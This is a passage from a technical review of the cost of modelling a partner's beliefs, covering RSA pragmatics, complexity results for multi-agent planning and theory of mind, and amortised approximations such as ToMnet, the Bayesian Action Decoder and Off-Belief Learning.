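Another option is to apply the RSA equations to each word in turn. A five-word description from a vocabulary of 1,400 then requires about 7,000 comparisons. Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts (2018) developed such a model in *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics*. The model has to assign meanings to unfinished sentences, so that a listener who has heard only "red" can already favour some objects over others.

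Cohn-Gordon and colleagues define the meaning of an unfinished sentence by counting how many of its possible completions are true of each object. This requires going through all the complete sentences, so their version saves no computation. A word-by-word speaker saves computation only if it gets these meanings from another source, such as a trained network.

A speaker that chooses word by word can also favour a different phrase from one that compares whole phrases. Suppose the objects are a red dress, a blue dress and a red hat, and the possible phrases are "dress", "red dress" and "red object". To refer to the red dress, the whole-phrase speaker says "red dress" with probability 0.50 and "dress" with probability 0.25. The word-by-word speaker says "red dress" with probability 0.38 and "dress" with probability 0.43, because the probability of starting with "red" is divided between "red dress"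 and "red object".

The word-by-word model is sometimes closer to human speech. English speakers often say "the red dress" when there is only one dress, while Spanish speakers are less likely to say "el vestido rojo". With a small penalty for each word, a model that compares whole phrases gives the phrase with the colour word a probability of 0.27 in both languages. The word-by-word model gives it 0.50 in English and 0.27 in Spanish, because an English speaker who begins with "red" has to add a noun, whereas a Spanish speaker who has said "vestido" has already identified the object and can stop.

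### Training a speaker in advance

A program can also do most of the computation before the conversation starts. In amortised inference, a network learns to approximate the result of a calculation that the program would otherwise repeat each time. Andreas and Klein tried a simple version by training a network to imitate the captions that their slower program had chosen. The network reached only 69% on the development scenes, compared with 83% for the slower program and 66% for plain captions.

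White, Mu and Goodman (2020), in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, succeeded with a different training signal. Their speaker network wrote a description, and a fixed listener network used it to estimate the probability of the right object. Training adjusted the speaker to raise that probability while keeping the description short, without giving it model captions to copy. This method never requires the sum over all utterances, in training or in use.

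They tested it on pictures of coloured shapes, with a vocabulary of 15 words, and on the colour patches, with a vocabulary of 1,400 words. They used separately trained listener networks to evaluate the descriptions.

- **Accuracy:** The amortised speaker reached 94% on the colour patches, compared with 67% for a network that ignored the other patches. On the shapes it came close to the full RSA calculation, which was feasible there because the vocabulary was so small.
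- **Speed:** It wrote a description in a single pass, about as quickly as an ordinary captioning network. Full RSA and a version that sampled five candidates were much slower, since both had to run the listener on many utterances.
- **Generalisation:** When training left out a colour, a shape or certain combinations, and every test then used them, the amortised speaker came closer to full RSA than any of the other methods.

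The speaker still depends on a model of its partner, but only during training. A network with the same structure, trained only on whether the listener succeeded, did no better than ordinary captions on the shapes and failed to learn at all on the colour patches.

The speaker would score lower than 94% with people. The same listening networks did worse with descriptions people had written, which suggests that the speaker had learned what suits neural networks. Its language had also drifted from ordinary English, and White and colleagues could not tell whether people would find its unusual phrases creative or confusing.

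### Estimating how far a partner reasons

These methods all fix the number of reasoning steps in advance, but partners may differ in how many they take. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) treat the number of steps as another unknown to infer from behaviour. This adds little computation to RSA because each layer is calculated from the one below. A program that has calculated the deepest layer already has the others, and can compare each layer's predictions with what the person said.

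Jacob and colleagues applied the method to 46,994 rounds of the colour game, from 948 pairs of people. The weakest of six groups of players fitted a model of literal speakers, who describe a colour without considering how a listener would interpret the description. Stronger groups fitted a mixture of literal and pragmatic speakers. When they instead divided the rounds by difficulty, pragmatic speakers appeared only in the hardest rounds, where the colours were most alike.

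Knowing the number of reasoning steps barely helped to predict which colour the speaker meant. A literal model was right 83.3% of the time and a model with one step of reasoning 83.0%. Estimating the number of steps for each skill group gave 84.0%, and estimating it by difficulty gave 82.7%. The literal model took all three colours as input and was trained on descriptions by people who could see them too, so it may have learned much of their pragmatic reasoning. A machine that only has to understand its partner in this game gains little from estimating how far the partner reasons.

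### Using language models to supply the alternatives

Every RSA calculation depends on the alternative utterances the speaker could have used. Researchers long listed these alternatives by hand, which restricted the model to small experiments. Language models can now generate suitable alternatives for almost any situation. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) uses language models to generate and evaluate alternatives, and fixed rules to choose among them. The rules come from theories of pragmatics other than RSA, but they also require alternatives.

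One test used sentences such as "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die". The roundabout wording suggests that something about the death was unusual, since the speaker could have said "killed". When asked directly, GPT-3.5 almost always chose the ordinary interpretation. When the program used its rules to compare the sentence with simpler alternatives that GPT-3.5 had proposed, it chose the unusual interpretation about 80% of the time. But the program was also only about 80% accurate when the speaker said "killed", where GPT-3.5 alone made almost no mistakes.

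The language model was better at proposing alternatives than at judging them. In a reference game, the program added details to a description to make it true of only one scene. It sometimes kept adding details after it had found such a description, because the language model had misjudged which scenes the description fitted. These scores show that a good list of alternatives is of limited use without a reliable way to judge them. GPT-3.5 was obsolete by 2026, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

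*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tests RSA itself with stronger models. In the party game Wavelength, a speaker sees a scale between two opposites, such as hot and cold, and a target number from 0 to 100. The speaker gives a short clue, and the listener guesses the number. For a target of 70 on the scale from hot to cold, one person gave the clue "early winter", and other people guessed 76 on average. The experiment used 100 problems and 708 human participants.

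As listeners, the largest models were nearly as accurate as people even without RSA, and adding it did not significantly improve their accuracy. The models' guesses were often overconfident, which left the RSA equations little to adjust. Models that reasoned step by step also often considered alternative clues without being told to.

RSA did help models choose clues. The program drew 32 candidate clues from a model and weighted each by the probability that the same model, acting as listener, would guess the target from it. The table shows the average distance between guess and target for clues from Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model from 2025.

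| Source of the clue | Error with human listeners | Error with Qwen3 32B as listener |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15.48 | 14.39 |
| Direct answers reweighted with RSA | 11.92 | 7.66 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 14.23 | 12.25 |
| Step-by-step reasoning reweighted with RSA | 11.61 | 6.79 |
| People | 8.98 | 9.85 |

For a target of 60 on a scale from short to long, the direct answer was "jeans", and people guessed 84 on average. With RSA the clue was "novella", and they guessed 49 on average. Clues chosen with RSA did better than human clues when Qwen3 32B was the listener, but worse when people were the listeners. The program had optimised its clues for a listener that shares the model's associations, a weakness that White and colleagues' speaker also had. The comparison favours the human clues, since they were the best of several that people had suggested for each problem.

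Sampling, amortisation and language models all reduce the number of utterances to consider. None of these experiments required an agent to learn a particular partner's vocabulary, so they do not address the number of possible lexicons. *On the Same Wavelength?* used single rounds, although people who play the real game learn how their friends think.

Hawkins and colleagues describe one way to reduce that computation, using a neural network that stores word meanings in its weights. The agent keeps a single set of weights, rather than a probability for every lexicon, and adjusts them in a few small steps as it hears a new partner speak. The starting weights represent the community's conventions, and the adjustments represent the partner's. This makes learning feasible for a full vocabulary and real images, but the agent has only one best guess about what its partner's words mean. The weights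 alone don't show when that guess is uncertain enough to call for a longer description.

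## Why the cost grows with the complexity of the partner's policy

The number of lexicons a partner might have grows exponentially with the number of words and objects. The number of policies grows even faster with the length of the partner's memory. In a repeated game where each player has two actions, such as the dinner game, each evening has four possible outcomes, so a partner who remembers the last m evenings can have 4ᵐ memories. A deterministic policy assigns one of the two actions to each memory, so there are 2^(4ᵐ) such policies. This count leaves out the choices for the first m evenings, when there is less to remember.

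| Rounds remembered | Different memories | Deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Checking every strategy a partner might use soon becomes infeasible as the partner's memory grows. *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Complete Memory-Size-Three Strategies* (2011) describes a tournament between all the strategies that react only to the opponent's last three moves. There are 32,768 of these, which make about 537 million pairs. Remembering a fourth move would give about 2 billion strategies, and the results for every pair would take more than an exabyte to store.

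### Many hypotheses can be cheap to track

However, Bob can sometimes handle a long list of hypotheses with few observations and little memory. With n numbers and n actions, the signalling game has n! codes, which is 24 for four numbers and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. But Bob can store what he learns in a table with one row per number. If Alice never makes a mistake, he fills in a row whenever he sees a new number, and fills in the last row by elimination. With twenty numbers, he needs only 19 informative rounds and 20 rows.

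A table like this works best when the posterior factorises, meaning that the probability of a whole policy is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Suppose Bob ignores that Alice uses each action for only one number. He keeps four probabilities for each number, 16 in all, and updates only the row for the number he has just seen.

This Bob makes the same decisions as one who tracks all 24 codes. If he has seen one number and Alice repeats its action, he gives that number a probability of 4/7 rather than 1, which is still high enough for him to guess it. If her action is new to him, he rules out the numbers he already knows and divides his belief equally among the others, as before.

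The policies of a partner with a short memory can factorise too. If the agent starts by giving every policy the same probability, the partner's response to one memory provides no information about its response to another. For a partner who remembers three rounds, the agent therefore needs only 64 separate probabilities instead of 1.8 × 10¹⁹. This removes one of the two exponentials, but the number of possible memories, 4ᵐ, still grows quickly. A partner who remembers ten rounds has over a million possible memories, and the agent cannot predict the response to any it has not yet seen.

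To generalise, the agent needs a prior that links the entries, such as one that favours simple policies like tit-for-tat. The posterior then no longer factorises, so the agent may have to compare whole policies again. Observations can also link the entries, as a speaker's choice of words does in the RSA model.

The difficulty of belief modelling therefore depends less on the size of the hypothesis space than on whether the agent can split the posterior into small parts and still learn from limited evidence.

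### What the hardness results are about

Computer scientists classify problems by the resources they need in the worst case, as Stenseke (2023) explains in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*. Four classes matter here, and each contains the ones before it:

- **P:** a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time.
- **NP:** a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- **PSPACE:** a computer can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
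- **NEXP:** a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the solution itself may be exponentially long.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in that class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. NEXP is provably larger than P, and computer scientists generally assume that NP and PSPACE are too.

Several hardness results come up in discussions of modelling a partner, but they concern different problems.

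| Problem | What the agent or planner knows | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Write policies for two agents who see different things | The task | NEXP-complete |
| Find the best response to a partner whose memory changes predictably | The task and the partner's policy | Polynomial |
| Find the best response to a partner whose memory changes at random | The task and the partner's policy | PSPACE-complete, even to approximate |
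| Find the best response to a weighted list of possible partners | The task and the list | Not polynomial, unless there is a fixed limit on the length of the list |
| Work out what people believe after a series of events | Their initial beliefs and the events | PSPACE-complete |

### Planning for two agents at once

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) considers a planner who has to write policies in advance for two agents that share a reward but see different things. The problem is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and an exact algorithm most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. The corresponding problem for a single agent is P-complete if the agent can see the state of the world and PSPACE-complete if it cannot.

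The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a coordination game. The puzzle is to cover an n × n grid with tiles, following rules about which types of tile can be next to each other.

1. A random process picks two squares of the grid and reveals the position of one square to each agent.
2. Each agent chooses a type of tile for its own square, without knowing the other agent's square.
3. The agents receive 0 if their choices pass a set of checks and −1 if they do not. If they have the same square, they must choose the same tile, and if their squares are neighbours, the tiles must fit together. The top left square must have a particular tile.

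The agents can be certain of receiving 0 only if both follow the same correct tiling of the whole grid. A 1,024 × 1,024 grid has over a million squares, but picking two of them at random takes only 40 bits. The policies can therefore be exponentially larger than the description of the game.

The NEXP result applies to agents that must invent a convention from scratch. When the partner's policy is fixed, one copy of the tiling already exists and the agent only has to match it, so the result is not evidence that modelling such a partner is intractable.

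*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state, a shared summary of the past from which both agents could plan. If a communication channel makes every observation public, the problem becomes a single-agent problem again. Communication does not always help this much, and Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* that adding it did not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problem they studied.

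### Responding to a partner whose policy is known

When the agent knows its partner's policy, it faces a POMDP whose state combines the task's state with the partner's memory. Game theorists often represent such a policy as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. The current state determines the partner's action, and the agent's action determines the next state. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

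If the agent knows the automaton and its starting state, it can always work out the current state. Its best response is then to repeat some cycle of actions, which a program can find in polynomial time. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1995) reports that this is still true if the partner picks its action in each state by tossing a biased coin. But if the next state is random, the agent can lose track of it. Freund and colleagues proved that even approximating the best possible payoff, to within a margin of error proportional to 1/√n for an automaton with n states, is then PSPACE-complete.

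More partners or more uncertainty can also make the problem hard. Itzhak Gilboa's *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games* shows that finding a best response to several known automata takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, but is hard otherwise. Ben-Porath's *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (1990) considers a single partner who might be using any of several automata. This problem can't be solved in polynomial time in general, but it can if the number of candidate automata is fixed in advance.

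The cost probably grows because an agent that plans exactly has to track the state each candidate policy would be in. With k candidates of n states each, there are up to nᵏ combinations of states. Three ten-state candidates give up to 1,000 combinations, and ten give up to 10 billion.

Ben-Porath's result applies directly to belief modelling, since HBA also looks for a best response to a weighted list of types. It shows that planning can be hard even if Bayes' rule is easy to apply to every type, and that a short list of simple types avoids the difficulty.

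### Working out what others believe

Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, study a problem in which an observer knows what everyone believed at the start and then watches a series of events, which some of the people involved may have missed or misunderstood. The observer does no planning and only has to decide whether a statement such as "Sarah believes that David believes the book is on the desk" is true at the end.

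The model uses dynamic epistemic logic, which represents beliefs with possible worlds. Someone believes a statement if it is true in every world they consider possible. When something happens, the observer copies each world once for every event that could have taken place in it. If there are up to e possible events at each of u updates, the number of worlds can grow by a factor of eᵘ.

Van de Pol and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete. The main part of their proof translates a standard PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, into this one. An example of such a formula is "there is a value of x such that, for every value of y, x or y is true", which is true because x can be set to true.

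1. Each variable gets its own agent, so there is an agent X for x and an agent Y for y.
2. Each variable also gets an update that doubles the number of groups of worlds. At the end there is one group for every combination of values, so m variables produce 2ᵐ groups.
3. Agent X cannot distinguish two groups that differ only in the value of x. "Agent X believes" therefore means "for every value of x", and "agent X considers it possible" means "for some value of x".

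The example becomes "agent X considers it possible that agent Y believes that x or y is true". A fast method for checking every statement about beliefs would therefore also check every quantified formula quickly.

Van de Pol and colleagues then looked for restrictions that would make the problem tractable. They considered seven quantities, including the number of agents, the number of basic facts and the nesting level of the statement. The problem is tractable when both the number of possible events per update, e, and the number of updates, u, are small, because the running time is eᵘ multiplied by a polynomial. With four possible events per update, five updates multiply the number of worlds by at most 1,024, but twenty can multiply it by about a trillion.

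The problem remains NP-hard even if the nesting level, the number of agents, the number of possible events per update and the length of the statement all stay constant, as long as the number of facts and updates can grow. An extended version of the work, *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, proves this for a single agent. Extra levels add to the computation needed to plan with nested models, but here the difficulty comes from the number of situations the observer has to distinguish.

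The original analysis left open 14 of the 128 possible combinations of restrictions. Bolander and Lequen (2022) settled all 14 in *Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates* and found that only two are tractable.

### The combination-lock partner

Some partners are hard to learn about, whatever method the agent uses. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, describe a partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma who defects until the agent plays a secret sequence of n moves. The partner then cooperates for as long as the agent defects, which raises the agent's payoff from at most 1 per round to 4. Freund and colleagues call this kind of partner a combination lock. Its policy is simple to describe, since an automaton with n + 1 states can carry it out.

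Until the agent plays the right sequence, partners with different secret sequences all behave the same way. Each failed attempt rules out only one of the 2ⁿ possibilities. Attempts can overlap, so the agent can test a new sequence in almost every round, but in the worst case it still needs about 2ⁿ rounds. At one round per second, this would take 17 minutes for n = 10, 12 days for n = 20 and 34 years for n = 30.

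A faster computer would not help, because the history contains too few observations to give the agent the information it needs. An agent that learns conventions separately from rules has the same problem. Belief modelling may even have an advantage, since an agent that knows people tend to choose certain sequences can give those sequences higher prior probability.

A combination lock is hard to learn against because the partner can withhold the reward until the agent enters the right sequence. Fortnow and Whang prove that, in matching pennies, an agent can learn to win against any deterministic automaton in a number of rounds polynomial in the automaton's number of states. The agent never has to change the partner's behaviour, because it can win any round by predicting the partner's move correctly. The same is true of the dinner game, since A can meet B wherever B goes.

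Freund and colleagues contrast this with a game called contract, in which the agent earns a point only if both players sign. Predicting a refusal earns nothing, so the agent has to find out what would make the partner sign. Many cooperative tasks are partly like this. If Bob always bails out in the signalling game, Alice earns nothing however well she predicts him.

The dinner game can also contain the lock if B acts at random. Suppose B tosses a coin every evening to choose a restaurant until A has completed a secret sequence of visits, and then always goes to Luigi's. A meets B only half the time until it completes the sequence.

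Knowing the length of the partner's memory does not remove the worst case. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) constructs a difficult opponent even for learners who know it. A more useful assumption is that an agent acting at random would soon bring the partner into every one of its states. Under this assumption, Freund and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for learning to play any game nearly optimally against automata that choose actions at random but change state predictably.

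A partner can also be unpredictable without hiding anything. Freund and colleagues note that a small circuit can choose its actions with a pseudo-random function of recent moves. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient program can distinguish the function's output from coin tosses. The agent may have seen enough to identify the policy in principle, but no method can identify it in a reasonable time.

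### Partners who keep adapting

*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no learning method can guarantee cooperation with every partner who is willing to cooperate. In its simplest example, Alice doesn't know which of two partners she has. One cooperates only as long as she plays her first action, and the other only as long as she plays her second. After a wrong move, either partner permanently switches to a safe action. Alice earns 2 per round if her partner cooperates and 1 if it plays safe. The best she can guarantee is an average of 1.5 per round, by choosing one action at random and keeping to it.

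Their main result excludes partners who never forgive. It assumes that if Alice committed to any one action, she would eventually earn a certain average payoff, regardless of what has happened so far, including her own mistakes. But the partner may take longer and longer to respond, in which case Alice never finds out which action would be best.

A milder form of this delay occurs in fictitious play, an ordinary learning rule in which the partner makes the best response to the agent's average behaviour so far. If A has gone to Luigi's on 1,000 evenings and then switches to Fabio's, B will not follow until A has made more than 1,000 visits there. If A tried Fabio's for only 500 evenings, A would wrongly conclude that B never goes there.

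Loftin and Oliehoek construct a more extreme partner for any learning method Alice might use. In a game where both players score 1 point if they choose the same action out of ten, she can average at least 0.3 points per round less than if she had committed to the best action from the start. They suggest assuming instead that the partner adapts in ways that make sense for the shared goal. An agent that models beliefs can limit its list of types to such partners, but the list then no longer covers every possible partner.

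### Can approximation remove the problem?

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that accepting an approximate answer does not, in general, avoid the hardness results, even though an agent rarely needs exact probabilities. They discuss the problem of finding the most probable combination of true and false hypotheses, given some observations and a network of probabilistic links. Many models of thought use this calculation, including those in Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's work on inverse planning.

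Finding the most probable combination is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the highest, or at least q for any q between 0 and 1. Accepting a less accurate answer therefore does not make the general problem tractable.

Approximate methods often run quickly in practice, but Kwisthout and colleagues point out that they do so only on a restricted range of problems. Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that exact calculation of probabilities is tractable if both the network's tree-width and the number of values each variable can take are limited. Tree-width measures how far the network's links are from forming a tree, a network without loops. Researchers know less about which restrictions make approximation tractable.

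Suppose a partner may or may not hold each of 20 beliefs. If each of its actions depends on only one belief, and the agent's prior treats the beliefs as independent, the agent needs to track only 20 separate probabilities. If every action depends on all 20 beliefs, the agent has over a million combinations to consider, because evidence about one belief can then change the probabilities of all the others.

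Approximation does solve some problems that are hard to solve exactly, including a larger version of the signalling game. Suppose Alice sometimes makes mistakes, and Bob uses the fact that each action stands for a different number. He can find her most probable code in roughly n³ steps by matching numbers to actions. To calculate the exact probability of that code, he has to add up the weights of all n! codes. This sum is a matrix permanent, and Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing permanents exactly is NP-hard. But Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda later found a polynomial-time method that estimates them as accurately as desired.

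By contrast, Freund and colleagues showed that when a partner's memory changes at random, the approximate problem is hard too. Anyone who proposes an approximation therefore has to identify what makes their problem easier than the general case.

### Are the worst cases rare?

The hardness results concern worst cases, such as a cook who waits for a secret sequence of moves before fetching an onion. A partner who wants to be understood has good reason to avoid such policies.

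Bolander and Lequen give an example in which reasoning about knowledge is much easier than the worst case. Two generals send a messenger back and forth to agree on an attack, and neither can be sure that the last message arrived. Each successful delivery adds another level of "I know that you know". Since each message either arrives or does not, 20 messages could turn two possible worlds into over two million. But a captured messenger can't deliver the next message, so most combinations are impossible and only 22 worlds remain.

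Planning for several agents also has easier cases. Goldman and Zilberstein identified classes of problem whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to P, depending partly on whether each agent's actions and observations are independent of the others'. They also found algorithms that produce an optimal plan in polynomial time for some tasks in which the agents must reach a goal.

These examples show that easy cases exist, but not how common they are. Van de Pol and colleagues point out that a model of standard psychological tests about false beliefs needed at most four possible events per action. However, such tests simplify everyday life. It isn't clear what should count as a single event or update in a real conversation, so nobody can tell whether e and u are usually small. Partners who learn are another reason for caution, since even a simple learning rule such as fictitious play depends on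 the whole history.

Shih and colleagues' claim is therefore correct for an agent that considers every possible policy and computes an exact best response. It need not hold for an agent with a short list of simple types, or one whose beliefs about its partner divide into small independent parts. Even a tractable method can be slow. For example, Bayesian Delegation needed hours of computation for each short simulation.

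## Cheaper approximations of belief modelling

The hardness results don't rule out approximations that exploit regularities in the partner or the task. For example, a partner may resemble others that a designer can simulate in advance, or have a strategy simple enough to describe in a sentence. Researchers have used these regularities to make belief modelling less computationally demanding, often by doing most of the work before the agent meets its partner.

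### Training a network to infer

An early example is ToMnet, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind*. Inverse planning runs a planner for every goal the partner might have. ToMnet replaces this with three neural networks:

1. A character network takes records of the partner's earlier games and condenses them into a short list of numbers.
2. A mental-state network does the same for the current game so far.
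3. A prediction network combines both summaries with the current situation, and outputs probabilities for what the partner will do next.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the networks together on the behaviour of many simulated agents. The trained weights act like a prior, and the summary of one partner acts like a posterior. In the simplest test, each simulated agent took each of five actions with a fixed probability, so ToMnet's predictions could be compared with the exact answer from Bayes' rule. They came close to it, although nobody had programmed the rule into the networks. The predictions were worse for agents from a different population than the training agents, as a Bayesian's would be with the wrong prior.

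ToMnet also learned to allow for false beliefs. The simulated agents could see only the 5 × 5 squares around them in an 11 × 11 grid. After an agent had seen its favourite object and walked away to complete another step of its task, the objects sometimes swapped places. If the swap happened out of the agent's sight, ToMnet, which had the whole grid as input, predicted that the agent would head back to the old location. It did so even when its training had included no swaps, though it overestimated how much distant changes would affect the agent. All these tests took place in simple grids, and Rabinowitz and colleagues did not use ToMnet to guide an agent's actions.

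A network's direct guess is less reliable when the partner is modelling somebody else. In *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) use networks only to generate hypotheses, which they then evaluate with a planner. They train the networks one nesting level at a time, starting from the lowest, on simulated games in which the true goals are known. During a new game, the program repeats three steps.

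1. A network takes the actions so far and draws a few hypotheses about the players' goals.
2. The planner works out how probable those actions would have been under each hypothesis.
3. The program multiplies this probability by the hypothesis's prior, divides by the probability with which the network draws that hypothesis, and rescales the results.

They tested this in a construction game with ten coloured blocks on a 20 × 20 grid. Alice wants to put two particular blocks together, which gives 45 possible goals. Bob infers her goal from her moves and tries either to help or to hinder her. An observer has to decide whether Bob is helping or hindering. Exact inference checks all 90 combinations of Alice's goal and Bob's, but the program was about as accurate with a sample of 6. Accuracy was much lower when it drew hypotheses at random, and ToMnet also did poorly.

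### Why a weak network is enough

The network that suggested Alice's goals was right about 17% of the time, while a random guess would be right 2% of the time. If each draw had a 17% chance of being the true goal, six independent draws would include it about 67% of the time, compared with 13% for six random draws. When the sample includes the true goal, the planner can identify it because it explains Alice's moves better than the other goals do.

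Dividing by the network's own probability also corrects its biases. Suppose two goals are equally likely in advance, but the network draws the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.2. Ten draws contain about six copies of the first and two of the second. After the division, the two sets have equal total weight (6 ÷ 0.6 = 2 ÷ 0.2). If Alice's moves were five times as probable under the second goal as under the first, the second goal ends up with five times the weight, as in the exact calculation.

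A wrong guess about Alice's goal may also be good enough if it is close to the right one, since the program only has to judge whether Bob is helping. Of the 44 wrong goals, 16 share a block with the right one. If Alice wants the yellow block next to the teal one and Bob carries the yellow block away from her, an observer who thinks she wants it next to the red one will still see that he is hindering her. Samples larger than 6 did not make the program's answers more accurate, but they brought its confidence closer to that of exact inference.

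The second test was a simulated road junction where buildings and other cars block drivers' views. A driver who infers that someone has not noticed a car may honk. Using 9 hypotheses worked about as well as using all 72, and the method still outperformed the alternatives when Jha and colleagues added a fourth car or made one driver inattentive. ToMnet never correctly predicted a honk.

These samples were 15 and 8 times smaller than the full lists, but the planner still has to run for every hypothesis in the sample. Jha and colleagues tested the method only up to level 2. They also generated the training games for the construction task with exact inference, which requires enough computing power to run the full calculation in advance. The partners in both tests were simulated agents that planned as the program assumed, so the results provide little evidence about partners with unexpected habits.

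### Tracking only what both players can infer

Nested beliefs arise because each player has information that the other has to guess. In Hanabi, however, everybody sees the hints, discards and successful plays. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses this to replace the hierarchy of nested beliefs with one public belief, the probability of each possible set of hidden cards given only what both players have seen. Both players can calculate it and will get the same result, so neither has to model the other's.

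A player who used only the public belief would ignore the partner's cards, which the player can see. The Bayesian Action Decoder solves this problem by choosing a rule that assigns an action to each hand the partner might hold, instead of choosing a single action.

1. From the public belief, the program chooses a rule that assigns an action to everything the player might be seeing. Both players know the rule.
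2. The player looks up the action for what they actually see, and takes it.
3. Both players rule out every possibility for which the rule would have given a different action.

In the signalling game, the rule might be "play A for 1 or 2, and B for 3 or 4". If Alice plays A, the probabilities of 1 and 2 in the public belief each rise from 1/4 to 1/2. Bob knows this and Alice knows that he knows, but neither has to represent the other's beliefs.

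An exact public belief is still too large for Hanabi, because two players can hold about 6.2 × 10¹³ combinations of hands at the start. Foerster and colleagues use a factorised approximation, which keeps separate probabilities for each card. With ten cards and 25 kinds of card, this takes about 250 numbers. To update them, the program draws possible hands (3,000 per update in training and 20,000 in the final tests) and checks for which hands the rule would have produced the observed action. The rule would also be too large to choose as a whole, so a network chooses the action for each possible observation separately.

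Separate probabilities for each card lose information, as they did with the two invented words in the section on pragmatic reasoning. There is only one red 5, so if it is probably the first card in a player's hand, it is less likely to be the second. The program partly corrects for this by repeatedly adjusting each card's probabilities to account for which cards are probably elsewhere.

The best agent averaged 24.17 points out of 25 over 100,000 games and got a perfect score in 58.6% of them. The best comparable network without the Bayesian update averaged 23.92 and got a perfect score in 47.5% of its games. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the agent's information about hidden cards came from conventions. For example, a hint about red or yellow cards meant that the partner's newest card was playable, and the partner played it on the next turn more than 80% of the time.

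The method avoids nested reasoning by assuming that each player knows the other's policy exactly. During training, the players even share the random numbers that determine which rule they try next. The agent is therefore uncertain only about the cards. If a stranger uses a red hint to mean something else, the agent will rule out the wrong hands and cannot detect the mistake.

### Fixing the interpretation of past actions

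*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) is designed for partners who have not trained together. It starts with a fixed reference policy, π₀, and trains a new policy, π₁. The agent assumes that all past actions came from π₀ and that all future actions will come from π₁. If π₀ acts at random, a partner's choice of hint reveals nothing beyond its literal content, so a hint that a card is green does not imply that the card is worth playing.

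Write h for the agent's history and x for the full situation, including the cards the agent can't see. The value of an action a is then

Q(a | h) = Σₓ P(x | h, π₀) × [r(x, a) + V(x, a)]

r(x, a) is the immediate reward, and V(x, a) is what the team would earn afterwards if everybody followed π₁. The policy π₁ favours actions with a high Q, using the same exponential formula as in inverse planning.

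This removes the regress because the interpretation of past actions no longer depends on the policy the agent is learning. On the last turn there is no future to consider, so the best action depends only on the beliefs that π₀ implies. The program can then work out the best action for the turn before it, and so on back to the first. Hu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is unique, so teams that train separately should arrive at the same one. The proof covers games in which players take turns, but in the dinner game both choose at once, so training could settle on either restaurant.

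The game with the cat, the dog and the light comes from this paper. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from separate self-play runs, about half the pairs earned 10 and the rest lost 10, depending on whether their light codes matched. Off-Belief Learning led Alice to remove the wall, for a net gain of 5 with any partner trained the same way. A level-1 player in a cognitive hierarchy could not find this solution. She bails out because she expects Bob to act at random in the future as well, even when he can see the animal.

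Using π₁ as the reference policy for another round of training can bring conventions back in a controlled way. The resulting level-2 agent assumes that its partner's past actions came from a sensible level-1 player, so it can draw conclusions from that player's choice of hints. The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. Other-Play is an earlier training method that discourages codes based on interchangeable features such as colours. The last column gives each agent's score when paired with a program trained to imitate people, using about 241,000 games from a website.

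| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With the imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.80 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.61 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.02 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.00 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |

In Hanabi self-play, two level-1 players can score 20.92 without any conventions, and three more levels add about 3 points. When the partner is an agent that imitates human players, nearly all the benefit comes from the second level. More levels can also lower the score. With one of the Other-Play agents as partner, the average fell from 15.99 at level 2 to 14.46 at level 4.

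### The cost of the simulator and the levels

Calculating P(x | h, π₀) exactly is infeasible in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues first train a belief network on games played by π₀ to predict a player's own hand one card at a time. At each turn in training, the program draws a hand from this network and sets up an imaginary game with those cards. It then simulates the agent's action and the partner's reply, and uses the resulting rewards to adjust π₁. This requires a simulator that can start from any imagined position, which is simple to build for a card game but much harder for a real kitchen.

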